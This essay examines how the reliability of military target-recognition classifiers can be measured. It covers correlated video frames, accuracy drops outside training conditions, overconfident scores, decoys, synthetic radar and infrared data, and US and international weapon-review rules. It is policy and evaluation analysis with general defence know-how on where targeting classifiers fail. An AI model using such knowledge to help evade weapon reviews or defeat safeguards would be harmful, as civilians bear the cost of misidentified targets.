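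The trials also have to be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Frames from the same video are far from independent. At 30 frames a second, a camera pointed at one parked truck records 3,000 images in 100 seconds. If the classifier gets the first one right, it will probably get nearly all of them right, and the tester has learned only how it performs on one truck, from one angle, in one kind of light.

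Frames from the same video tend to resemble each other, so published military test sets are smaller than they look. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 654 aerial frames from 13 videos, all shot at one site in France. For a classifier that made no errors on those frames, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 0.5 percent if the frames were independent, but about 21 percent if each video counted as a single trial.

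The truth is somewhere between the two. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per video and *r*, normally between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results within a video are. With about 50 frames per video and an *r* of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the 654 frames give about as much information as 26 independent ones.

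Researchers can also thin out the frames before they start. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) kept only every tenth frame of one drone dataset because neighbouring frames hardly differed. Thinning removes near-duplicates but adds no new places or vehicles. The Ukrainian images in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how classifiers fail in real conditions, come from just three public videos.

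Frame counts can make training data look better than it is in the same way. The South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculated that this is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. They acknowledge that the developers probably chose the frames carefully, in which case they may be more useful than ten hours of continuous film. A buyer would need to know how many different vehicles, places and days the frames show.

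### What happens outside familiar conditions

Most recent studies report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and sensitivity across all thresholds. The software has to find each object as well as classify it, and the box it draws counts as correct only if it overlaps a hand-drawn one enough. A score of 60 does not mean that the software recognised 60 percent of the vehicles. Studies with different overlap rules aren't directly comparable, so the useful figure is usually the drop in score within one study.

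*YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on US Army infrared video of four kinds of vehicle, filmed by a ground camera in a desert at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. The detector scored 99.6 on other images from the same distances, but 37.7 at 3 kilometres, half a kilometre beyond the training range. Scores at 3 kilometres ranged from 62.2 for the T-72 tank to 16.3 for the civilian pickup.

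The first score, 99.6, is probably inflated. The frames came from one-minute videos of vehicles driving in circles, so many test images were likely near-copies of training images. The score dropped partly because the vehicle looked smaller in the picture and probably also because the first score was too high. Either way, 99.6 would have been a poor guide to the weapon's performance half a kilometre farther out.

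Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO measured a similar effect from the air. Their infrared vehicle detector scored 63.3 on datasets like its training data and 50.8 on an unfamiliar set with a similar viewpoint. It scored 25.6 on another unfamiliar set, filmed from 5 to 20 metres up, much lower than the training flights. When the researchers added real infrared images from the two unfamiliar sets to the training data, the scores on those sets rose to 67.5 and 52.3 respectively. Unfamiliarity therefore caused most of the failure at low altitude. An army can close such a gap if it discovers it and can collect the right kind of images.

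Liezenga and colleagues tested how well detectors work without military training data. They ran eight families of freely available detectors, trained on civilian images, on footage of tanks, other vehicles and people at military sites. The best score on aerial footage was 27, and no model reached 10 on small objects seen from the air under a stricter overlap rule. The task was easier than real target recognition because the researchers merged all vehicles into one class, so a tank labelled "vehicle" counted as correct.

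Some of those failures would matter little in practice. When a model drew its box around a tank but left out the gun barrel, the overlap fell, which could lower the score, even though an operator would still have seen the tank. But a more forgiving rule would not raise the 27 to a good score, and the researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

Other groups report similar results. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, lists differences in road layout, vehicle type, lighting and camera angle among the changes that degrade detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) found large differences in performance even among the field's most widely used benchmarks. Classified models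 trained on an army's own imagery may do much better than these published ones, but they would still need testing outside the conditions they were trained on.

### When the confidence score is wrong

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the confidence score also dropped, because the system could then hold back or alert an operator. In a US Air Force test that became public in December 2021, the score stayed high when accuracy fell. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described the test. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried them in its news digest.

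An experimental program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. On data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but Simpson put its confidence in its answers at 90 percent. He blamed the training data. Simpson didn't say how many images were used or how the testers measured either percentage, so the test is better evidence that such a failure can happen than of how often it does. The program is also five years old.

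This failure is called poor calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time. To measure calibration, testers group the answers by score, compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that were correct, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the Air Force test, the gap was about 65 percentage points.

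A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. On the road with 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles, a program that gave every vehicle a 1 percent chance of being a target would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell targets from other vehicles. Calibration can also fail when the proportion of targets changes, even if the vehicles look the same. If developers calibrate the scores on equal numbers of tanks and civilian cars, an alarm scored at 0.99 may be right only half the time on that road, where tanks are much rarer.

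*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors moved to new settings, finds that calibration often breaks under dataset shift, and that the errors can differ by class, object size or part of the image. A single correction for the whole system may therefore leave it overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

Attempts to improve calibration can make it worse. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied the detection of people in infrared drone images, where a person fills less than a thousandth of the picture. Calibration error, for which 0 is perfect, was slightly higher where people stood out least from the background. A common remedy lowers the model's confidence whenever the box it draws around a person overlaps the hand-drawn box by less than half. In this study, the remedy increased the error at every level of contrast, from 0.069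 to 0.076 in the worst case.

The cause was that the same shift in position reduces overlap much more for a small box than for a large one. If a box 32 pixels wide and 96 high is two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too low, it still overlaps the correct box by 87 percent. For a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high, the same shift cuts the overlap to 30 percent. The training therefore treated boxes that sat on a person as mistakes, and the model learned to give them low confidence. When Zhang and Su judged the boxes by distance instead, the error was lower than with the common remedy. They measured that gain with their own distance rule, although a separate check on the centres of the boxes agreed. Before accepting a calibration figure, a buyer should ask what the testers counted as a correct answer.

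Developers can also correct the scores after training by checking them against labelled images, but this repairs only the scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with street scenes in which such a correction improved calibration in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The correction also needs labelled images from the new conditions, which an army may not have on the first day of a campaign.

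### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Besides conditions such as snow, a classifier faces enemies who try to fool it. They hide vehicles, build decoys and disturb sensors. Defense One's report on the Air Force test warned that false data could exploit the same weakness. Deception can make a target look harmless or draw an attack onto something that isn't a target.

Trial counts can prove only a limited amount because the 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will have the same mixture of easy and hard ones as the test cases. An opponent who finds a weak point will produce the hard case repeatedly, so a failure that occurred once in 3,000 trials could become common within weeks. Tests in which a team plays the enemy can find such weak points, but they can't measure how often a real enemy will exploit them. A reliability figure measured against last year's decoys may not hold against new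 ones, so an army that relies on it needs a way to detect when it is no longer accurate.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Even perfect measurements of a classifier's reliability would not settle how reliable it must be. Liezenga and colleagues, who include engineers from several European defence companies, say that what "reasonable performance" means in military use is an open question. International law requires states to review new weapons but sets no error rate for them. The three main candidates for a standard are a fixed error rate, parity with a human, and parity with existing weapons.

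A fixed false-alarm rate, such as no more than one per 1,000 civilian vehicles, is the easiest requirement to write into a contract. Testers can check it before the weapon is used, and it is the same for every supplier. But it allows ten false alarms a day on a road that carries 10,000 civilian vehicles daily, and almost none over a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. A limit on the share of attacks that hit the wrong thing would be closer to what matters, but that share depends on local traffic, which manufacturers don't control.

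Some people would set the acceptable error rate near zero, a possibility that *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) discusses for weapons that have to recognise surrender. A near-perfect standard is at least arguable because soldiers who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all, and machines have no obvious upper limit on their performance. Sparrow also points out that nobody can demonstrate perfection, since a system that has never failed may still fail later.

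Using human performance as the standard for reliability avoids the need to pick a number. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a military may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers could. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks autonomous weapons might meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

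How reliable a classifier must be depends on which human performance serves as the benchmark. Sparrow distinguishes what soldiers actually achieve from what one can reasonably expect of them, because real soldiers are sometimes negligent or don't bother to check whether an enemy has surrendered. A machine that only matched their actual record would reproduce the results of that negligence. People who care mainly about reducing the number of deaths still have reason to accept the actual record as the benchmark, since any improvement on it saves lives. Those who think each surrendering soldier is owed proper care should demand the performance one can reasonably expect.

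The legal scholar Marta Bo objects that there are too few statistics on human targeting errors to make the comparison. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress, that there are extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot, and that statistics from Iraq and Afghanistan show how often people misidentify targets. The shooting figures are little help, since they measure aim after someone has chosen a target. The misidentification figures are more relevant, but an error rate also requires a count of the decisions soldiers got right, which is harder to obtain. For recognition alone, an army could fill part of the gap by testing trained operators and the classifier on the same video under the same time limit. If the operators wrongly picked one civilian vehicle in 100 as a target, it would take about 300 independent trials with civilian vehicles, all without error,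 to show that the classifier was no worse.

Other critics reject the comparison itself. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) argues that the law of war was designed around human abilities and limits, and that replacing human decisions matters even when machines perform well. Bo adds that obeying the law takes more than recognising objects. Heller answers that it would be wrong to refuse a weapon that killed fewer civilians, and that telling a pickup from a tank is the same task for a soldier and a machine. He is right about that task, but recognising vehicles is only part of an attack. A classifier could do it as well as human operators and still be no help in judging whether an attack would kill too many bystanders.

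A classifier with the same average error rate as human soldiers can also differ from them in how its mistakes cluster. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand drones running the same model will all misidentify the same unfamiliar type of farm lorry, perhaps at about the same time.

The third standard compares the new weapon with the ones it would replace. Wood recommends a version that compares people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones. A committee of the US National Academies that advised the Air Force on testing likewise expected users to judge a system with AI against its performance before AI was added. This standard is practical because armies already test their existing weapons and accept that they make errors. It also keeps expectations realistic. Nobody expects an artillery shell to make new judgements on its way to a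 trench that holds only soldiers, so Wood argues that a drone confined to the same trench for a short time may not need to make them either.

The number of mistakes per enemy vehicle destroyed is a fairer basis for comparison than the hit rate, though it is harder to measure. CSIS estimates that software flying the final approach raises the success rate of small attack drones about fivefold. If people choose the wrong target as often as before, such a drone will also hit about five times as many wrong targets per launch. But destroying the same number of enemy vehicles would take fewer launches, so the number of mistakes per vehicle destroyed need not rise.

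Wood's article appears to have drawn no direct published reply, but one of Bo's objections to Heller also applies to it. She points out that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not show how a model will work in new circumstances. Wood would leave much of that problem to competent users who know a weapon's limits. The crew of a conventional gun can look up how much more widely its shells scatter as the range increases. But the score of the infrared detector in *YOLOatr* fell from 99.6 to 37.7 over half a kilometre, and users could not have predicted that drop from the first score. Parity with existing weapons is the most practical of the three standards if an army has tested the classifier in conditions like those it is about to meet. Without such tests, the army has no error rate for those conditions to compare with the gun's.

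## How far synthetic data and simulation can show reliability

An army can rarely test a classifier on real images from the conditions the classifier will soon face. Even a captured enemy vehicle is only one version of its type, and testers would have to record it from every side, with the turret turned and the fuel tanks on and off, on tarmac, grass and wet soil. Developers therefore make synthetic images, and the US military also accepts simulated results in its formal weapon tests.

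Radar recognition needs the most images, because a small change of angle rearranges the bright dots that make up a vehicle's radar image. Covering ten vehicles at half-degree steps all the way round, at three downward viewing angles, takes 21,600 images. That covers only one version of each vehicle on one kind of ground, and 30 kinds would take 648,000. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, report that a single graphics card can produce that many in less than four hours. They work for the French company Scalian DS and France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, which helped to fund the research.

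### From a 3D model to a radar image

A simulator starts with a 3D model of the vehicle, built from many small flat surfaces. Camus and colleagues took one model for each class from the internet and assigned generic materials to the surfaces. Their simulator, Salsa, places the model on bumpy ground and traces rays from the radar's position as they bounce between hull, turret and soil. It adds up the returning signals, plots them as an idealised image, blurs that image to the resolution of the real radar and adds noise.

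While the classifier trains, another program randomly varies the background, noise, resolution and vehicle position in the synthetic images. Developers hope that, with enough variety, real images will fall within the range the classifier has seen.

The same company's older simulator, MOCEM, searches the 3D model for the shapes that dominate a radar image, such as flat plates and right-angled corners, and calculates the signal from each with a formula instead of tracing rays.

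The French team ran both simulators in a fast mode, which saves time by calculating the view from only one point on the flight path. A real radar builds its image from many pulses as the aircraft moves, and a reflection can fade along the way. The team also ignored the way edges scatter radar waves, kept each vehicle's turret in one position and left out nearby trees and walls.

### Tests on real radar images

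The French team tested its classifiers on the real radar images in MSTAR, a public dataset from the 1990s. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes MSTAR as the standard benchmark for radar recognition, though one with weaknesses. In the usual test, developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below horizontal and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. The images show ten classes of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, troop carriers, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

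In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), Camus, Houssay and colleagues trained models only on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The 2026 study used the same design to examine the effect of the ground.

| Study | Synthetic images used for training | Accuracy on 3,203 real images |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | MOCEM only | 80.6% |
| 2025 | Salsa only | 86.4% |
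| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa | 87.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, flat ground | 79.4% |
| 2026 | Salsa, worst of nine rough grounds | 82.3% |
| 2026 | Salsa, best of nine rough grounds | 86.4% |
| 2026 | Salsa, all nine rough grounds, five models averaged | 87% |

In 2025 the team used the same 3D models, materials and learning method with both simulators, so the gap of almost six percentage points between them came from how they calculate reflections. Combining the two helped a little, probably because each makes up for some of the other's simplifications.

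The 2026 results show how much can depend on a detail that a developer might think unimportant, the way radar signals bounce between a vehicle and the soil beside it. Leaving those reflections out lowered the score by 8.5 points compared with the best ground, and choosing the wrong roughness lowered it by up to 4. The 86.4 percent for the best ground slightly overstates performance, since the researchers could identify that ground only by looking at the test results. The 87 percent from training on all nine grounds is more useful, because an army could do the same without knowing where it will fight. But the test can't show how well the method works on varied ground because, as far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field.

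Earlier researchers had reported even higher accuracy from synthetic training images, on an easier test. In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a collection that pairs about 1,300 real radar images, some of them from MSTAR, with synthetic copies. Its makers used 3D models of the same vehicles and adjusted them with notes and photographs from the recording campaign. They also shifted each real image to line the vehicle up with its synthetic copy, which is possible only if the vehicle's identity is already known. Inkawhich and colleagues trained several models on the synthetic half of SAMPLE and, by averaging them, reached almost 95 percent accuracy on the real half.

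Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, repeated this test with the original, unshifted images and added other versions of two of the vehicles. The best accuracy fell to 66 percent. A single model using the same method had scored 89.5 percent on the easier test, so the like-for-like loss was about 23 points. Most of the synthetic images still came from 3D models of the exact vehicles in the test.

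The researchers saw a related problem when they trained the same methods on their own, less exact simulations. Training appeared to go well every time, and the classifiers' poor performance became clear only on real images.

Training on real images doesn't remove the problem either. In the same 2022 study, classifiers trained on real images of one T-72 recognised that tank 93 percent of the time, but T-72s with different equipment only 72 percent of the time. The standard MSTAR test uses images of the same vehicles at the same spots in the field for both training and testing. Classifiers trained on real images have reached 95 percent on this test, but that overlap makes the figure a doubtful standard for judging the 88 percent reached with simulation.

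A blind test also counts in the French team's favour. Researchers who work on the same public images for years may gradually fit their methods to those images, and a blind test is the right way to check for this. In 2025, Camus and colleagues reported similar accuracy in such a test, but gave no figures. The test used a second set of real images, with different targets and a different radar, that the people making the synthetic data and training the models had never seen.

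### What ten classes leave out

Every MSTAR test image shows one of the ten vehicles, and the classifier must choose among ten labels. An accuracy of 88 percent therefore measures how well the classifier tells those vehicles apart. The test contains no cars, vans, buses, ambulances or tractors, and the closest to a civilian vehicle is the bulldozer, which the classifier recognised 99 percent of the time. The test therefore does not measure false alarms. It also does not measure detection, because each image is already cropped to a single vehicle.

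The 3,203 images also show only 14 individual vehicles, because eight classes have one vehicle each and two have three. Since the vehicles were all in one field, the images provide much less evidence than 3,203 independent trials would.

The classifier trained on both simulators called 20 percent of the T-72 images T-62s. That mistake would do little harm if only the enemy used these tanks, but it would be unacceptable if an ally used one of them. Counting the two as a single class of main battle tank raises the overall accuracy to 92 percent. A system for real use would need tests with many unknown objects and an option to answer "none of these". Simulation could supply unknown objects cheaply, but only those that someone had thought to model.

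### Camera and infrared images

Synthetic images have worked less well as the only training data for cameras than for radar. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on 449 real photographs. When trained only on 2,250 images rendered from 3D models, its average precision was 26.6 out of 100. With eight real photographs of each type, 120 in all, it scored 62.9, and with 24 of each it scored 83.1.

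Adding the rendered images to real photographs still helped, raising the score from 62.9 to 77.8 with eight photographs per type and from 83.1 to 87.9 with 24. The team also trained an image generator on the same few photographs and used it to create new scenes. This raised the eight-photograph score to 70.9, a smaller gain than the rendered images gave, but it didn't require building 3D models. The test photographs came from the web and were mostly close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find, so the results reveal little about performance on small vehicles seen from a drone.

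These scores aren't directly comparable with the radar accuracies, but the contrast is large. One reason may be that a radar image depends mainly on shape and material, which a 3D model contains, while a photograph also depends on paint, dirt and light. The French team also varied its images heavily during training. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, cites several studies in which adding variety helped more than adding realism. The researchers consider it an open question why a few real images help so much. The real images may stop the model from relying on quirks found only in the synthetic ones.

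Infrared is harder to simulate because an ordinary photograph doesn't show which parts of a vehicle are warm. Eker and colleagues used image generators to turn colour photographs from drones into artificial infrared images. The generator that did best overall produced a little over half the improvement of real infrared training images on the more familiar of their two test sets, and a little under half on the low-altitude set.

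Much of that gain came from showing the detector new roads, angles and vehicle sizes rather than heat. Photographs converted to grey also show these, and they gave about half the improvement of real infrared images on the first set and 30 percent of it on the second. One generator lowered the score by 4.5 points on each set. It sometimes moved vehicles while redrawing the scene, so the boxes marking them in the original photographs no longer fitted.

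### Why testing with synthetic images is riskier than training with them

In all these studies, developers trained classifiers on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. *SDQM* (2025), a study of how to measure the quality of synthetic data, calls this the established method. If the synthetic images are poor, the classifier does badly on the real test, and the developers find out before anyone uses it. But if the test images are also synthetic and poor, the classifier may get a misleadingly high score, and the results won't show the mistake.

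Unlike real test images, synthetic ones also let a tester add fog to a scene while keeping the vehicle, the angle and the light exactly the same, so any drop in the score must come from the fog. They can show rare or dangerous situations too. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, researchers have studied synthetic images much less for testing than for training, and the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test depend on how faithful the simulation is.

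### The argument for simulated trials

The case for replacing field trials with simulated ones rests on four premises:

1. A classifier responds only to the image it receives, so it will give the same answer to a simulated image as to a real one if the two match in every respect that affects its answer.
2. Engineers can build a simulator whose images match real ones in those respects.
3. They can also make the mixture of simulated cases match the mixture that the weapon will meet.
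4. A simulator can run far more trials than an army could ever fly.

If all four are true, simulated trials estimate the real error rate more precisely than any affordable field trial could.

The first premise is sound for the classifier, though a field trial also tests the lens, the onboard computer and the operator. The fourth premise is plainly true. Salsa makes 21,600 images in about seven minutes. At that rate, it would take about ten minutes to produce the 30,000 images needed to show a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000.

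The second premise is more plausible than it may sound, because simulated images only have to affect the classifier as real ones would, even if they don't look real to a person. Testers can check this by comparing the classifier's scores on real and simulated versions of the same conditions. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) describes such a check for software that detects people in the dark. The detector scored about the same on ordinary photographs darkened with a careful model of camera noise as it did on real night photographs. A cruder darkening method gave scores further from the real ones. However, under a strict rule for how closely the detector's boxes must fit the people, the scores differed even with the careful method.

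*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' accuracy in labelling images with artificial disturbances and images with real ones. Depending on the measure, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.86, where 1 is the maximum. That makes simulation a reasonable way to pick the more robust of two models. But a high correlation doesn't show that the simulated error rate is right, because a simulator that made every model look 20 percentage points more accurate than it is could still give a correlation of 1.

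Agreement between simulated and real tests can also disappear outside the usual range of conditions. *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* (2025) compared the two for software that works out where a person is looking. At normal brightness, the effects of image noise in simulated and real tests correlated at about 0.95, but at five times that brightness the correlation was close to zero. Checking the simulator only at normal brightness would not have revealed this.

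The third premise is the hardest to defend for a weapon. A tester has to decide how many simulated vehicles are tractors, how many stand under nets and how many are decoys, and the enemy will try to make those guesses wrong. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that some real-world variation may be impossible to predict and therefore to model.

### Errors that training and testing share

Using the same simulator for training and testing can hide the simulator's errors. In the 2022 study, the 3D model of an anti-aircraft vehicle had a log strapped to its back, as the real vehicle did, but the simulator treated the log as metal. A classifier trained on those images could learn to recognise the vehicle partly by a bright reflection that the real log would not produce. Test images simulated from the same 3D model would contain the same reflection, so relying on it would improve the classifier's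 score, no matter how many test images were used.

Mathematicians call a similar mistake the "inverse crime". It concerns methods that work backwards from a measurement to its cause, such as from a radar echo to the shape of an object. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, describes it as using the same model both to create artificial measurements and to interpret them, and questions whether researchers should always avoid it. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) applies the objection to its own experiments, which used one process to create both training and test images. It defends them on the grounds that they only compared methods with one another, and a flaw in the images should affect all the methods alike. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it doesn't help a military that needs to know how often a weapon will be wrong.

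A partial remedy is to test with a different simulator. *AdjointFlow* (2026) did this with a method for working backwards from measurements, training it on data from one numerical solver and testing it on data from less precise ones. This can expose a model that has learned the quirks of one program, but not an error in the physics that the programs share. Training on Salsa and testing on MOCEM would be a stronger check, since the two simulators calculate reflections differently. But in the 2025 study they used the same 3D models, so a log wrongly labelled as metal would have appeared as metal in both.

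The 2026 study gives a rough measure of how far a simulated test can mislead. Camus and colleagues tested the classifiers trained on all nine grounds on simulated copies of the 3,203 MSTAR images. They made these copies harder to classify, to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. The classifiers averaged 93.6 percent accuracy on the copies and 87 percent on the real images, so the simulated test gave an error rate of 6.4 percent, about half the real rate of 13 percent.

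The same simulated test predicted the effect of the ground much better. In simulation, classifiers trained on one kind of ground lost 3.7 points on average when tested on another, and the choice of rough ground changed results on real images by up to 4 points. An engineer deciding whether to vary the ground during training would have made the right decision from simulation alone.

These results show why more simulated trials can't replace field trials. The real error rate equals the simulated error rate plus a gap, which here was 6.6 percentage points. Simulated trials reduce the uncertainty about the simulated rate, but only field trials can measure the gap. To show that the real rate is below one in 1,000, testers would have to know the gap to within a tenth of a percentage point. That would take thousands of field trials, about as many as the simulator was supposed to replace. Simulation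 can replace more field trials when a looser limit is enough, or when testers have good reason to think that a gap measured in one setting will stay the same in another.

### How testers validate a simulator

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the US rules for simulations that stand in for live data in operational tests. A test agency must accredit each simulation, which means formally accepting it for a stated use. The agency must set the acceptable uncertainty at the start, and it can't accredit the simulation until someone has validated it for the part of the weapon's operating range where testers will use it. So validating a radar simulator on tanks in open desert would not be enough to accredit it for tanks between houses.

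The manual also calls for a loop of "predict, live test, refine". Testers use the simulation to predict the result of a live test, run the test, and then correct the simulation. Predicting first makes the check harder to pass, because engineers can adjust almost any simulator to match results they have already seen.

This approach accepts simulated trials but makes them depend on live ones, which is the right response to shared errors. It is weak where classifiers need it most, because the manual allows simulated targets when real ones aren't available, and testers have the least live data to validate simulations of those targets. An army could partly get round this by simulating its own tanks from the kind of public 3D models it would have to use for the enemy's, then measuring the gap between results on simulated and real images. That gap would be a fair guide to the one for enemy vehicles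 only if the public models of those vehicles were about as good.

Real images of enemy vehicles remain scarce, and an image used for training can't also serve as an independent test, so developers have to choose how to use each one. Camus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that such images seem more useful for adjusting the simulator and validating the classifier than for training. Fokkinga and colleagues, however, found with camera images that eight real photographs per vehicle type improved the detector more than thousands of rendered ones. Their test set had about 30 photographs of each type. Even if every one had been independent and correctly classified, that would only have shown an error rate below about 10 percent for each type.

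Validation also takes time. *Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at an American defence contractor, describes the usual cycle for simulating airborne threats: build the model, calibrate it with flight data and get it accredited. Accreditation alone often takes months, while an enemy can modify a drone in weeks, so some models are obsolete before they are finished. The engineers were promoting their own faster, AI-based method. The mismatch would apply equally to models of ground vehicles, which can be fitted with new nets, cages or decoys.

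## What must be tested and approved before use

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for air-defence vehicles, recognises them with a camera and attacks them without human approval. Under Directive 3000.09 it is an autonomous weapon, so three senior officials must approve the project before formal development begins. The Army must then test the munition in realistic conditions, have lawyers review it, and get senior approval again before troops use it. The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate for the classifier at any of these stages.

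### What the tests have to show

The Department of Defense directive requires verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. It also requires developmental tests, which engineers run while they can still change the design, and operational tests, in which troops use the system in conditions close to combat.

The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the munition works as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that failures are rare and limited in their effects. If the munition can't stay within that time and area, for example because it has lost satellite navigation and drifted out of its square, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input.

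The directive's definition of failure covers the effects of decoys and jamming as well as software errors, so the Army can't exclude inflatable decoy launchers from its tests just because the enemy deploys them. The directive calls for the Army to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not to reach the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. It does not define "acceptable".

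These duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the Army uses. A version of the munition that needs an operator to approve each target would not require senior review, but the Army would still have to test it. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans only for major programmes and others that the Director's office oversees. The service must still test a cheap drone outside that group, but it doesn't need the Director to approve its test plan.

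### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

The first review takes place early, when there is only a design and a set of plans to judge. The reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the planned tests are rigorous enough given the harm an unintended attack could cause. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review beforehand.

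Before the Army fields the munition, officials must review it a second time, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They need evidence as well as plans. Tests must have assessed the munition's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Army also needs a system for detecting changes in the surroundings or the incoming data that could make the munition fail. The Army couldn't avoid this review by calling the munition a prototype, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding.

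Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts some autonomous ones from senior review:

- Weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.
- Supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way, again by targeting objects.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

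An uncrewed jet could therefore avoid senior review if it shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, but not if it hunts enemy bombers. The Army's munition doesn't qualify because it searches for targets and nobody supervises its attacks. When a service relies on an exemption, Pentagon purchasing rules must require it to document the reason before development and again before fielding.

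In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review. The waiver clause has no time limit, and it does not cover the directive's separate sections on testing and on the services' duty to hold legal reviews. On a plain reading, an urgently needed munition still requires tests and a legal review, but senior officials no longer have to check that the Army has obtained them.

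The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the weapons it has reviewed, the approvals it has refused or the waivers it has granted, and little about any of these is public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewing officials are strict, or how often a military service avoids review by calling a weapon semi-autonomous.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the result.

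A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. The answer to the last question depends largely on blast radius and scatter for an artillery shell, whereas for the Army's munition it depends on how the classifier responds to everything in the search area other than the target.

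The reviewer would need the false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles in the places where the Army plans to fight, and the number of independent trials used to measure it. A mobile crane, with its long arm and heavy chassis, might look like a missile launcher, so the tests should include cranes even if the classifier has no class for them. The reviewer would also need to know which confidence threshold crews will use and whether they can change it. An average precision score can't replace these figures, because it isn't tied to any one threshold.

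Suppose the munition raises one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles and passes 40 civilian vehicles on each search over farmland. In 100 searches it would pass 4,000 civilian vehicles and raise about four false alarms, each of which could become an attack. In a desert where it passed one civilian vehicle every ten searches, the expected number of false alarms would be 0.01. A reviewer could reasonably approve the munition for the desert but not for the farmland. That restriction would protect people only if commanders knew about it and the munition could stay within the approved area.

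Approval under Article 36 doesn't make every later attack lawful. The review covers the weapon and its expected use, and the commander must still judge each attack by who and what is in the area at the time.

### Learning assurance in civil aviation

Directive 3000.09 requires robust software but doesn't explain how to develop a classifier that meets it. Civil aviation engineers are developing a method for this called learning assurance. Conventional aircraft software is easier to check because engineers can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. No line of code in a trained model corresponds to "recognise a lorry at dusk", so learning assurance also traces requirements to the training and test data.

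The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean introduced the method in 2020. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, has since been turning it into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

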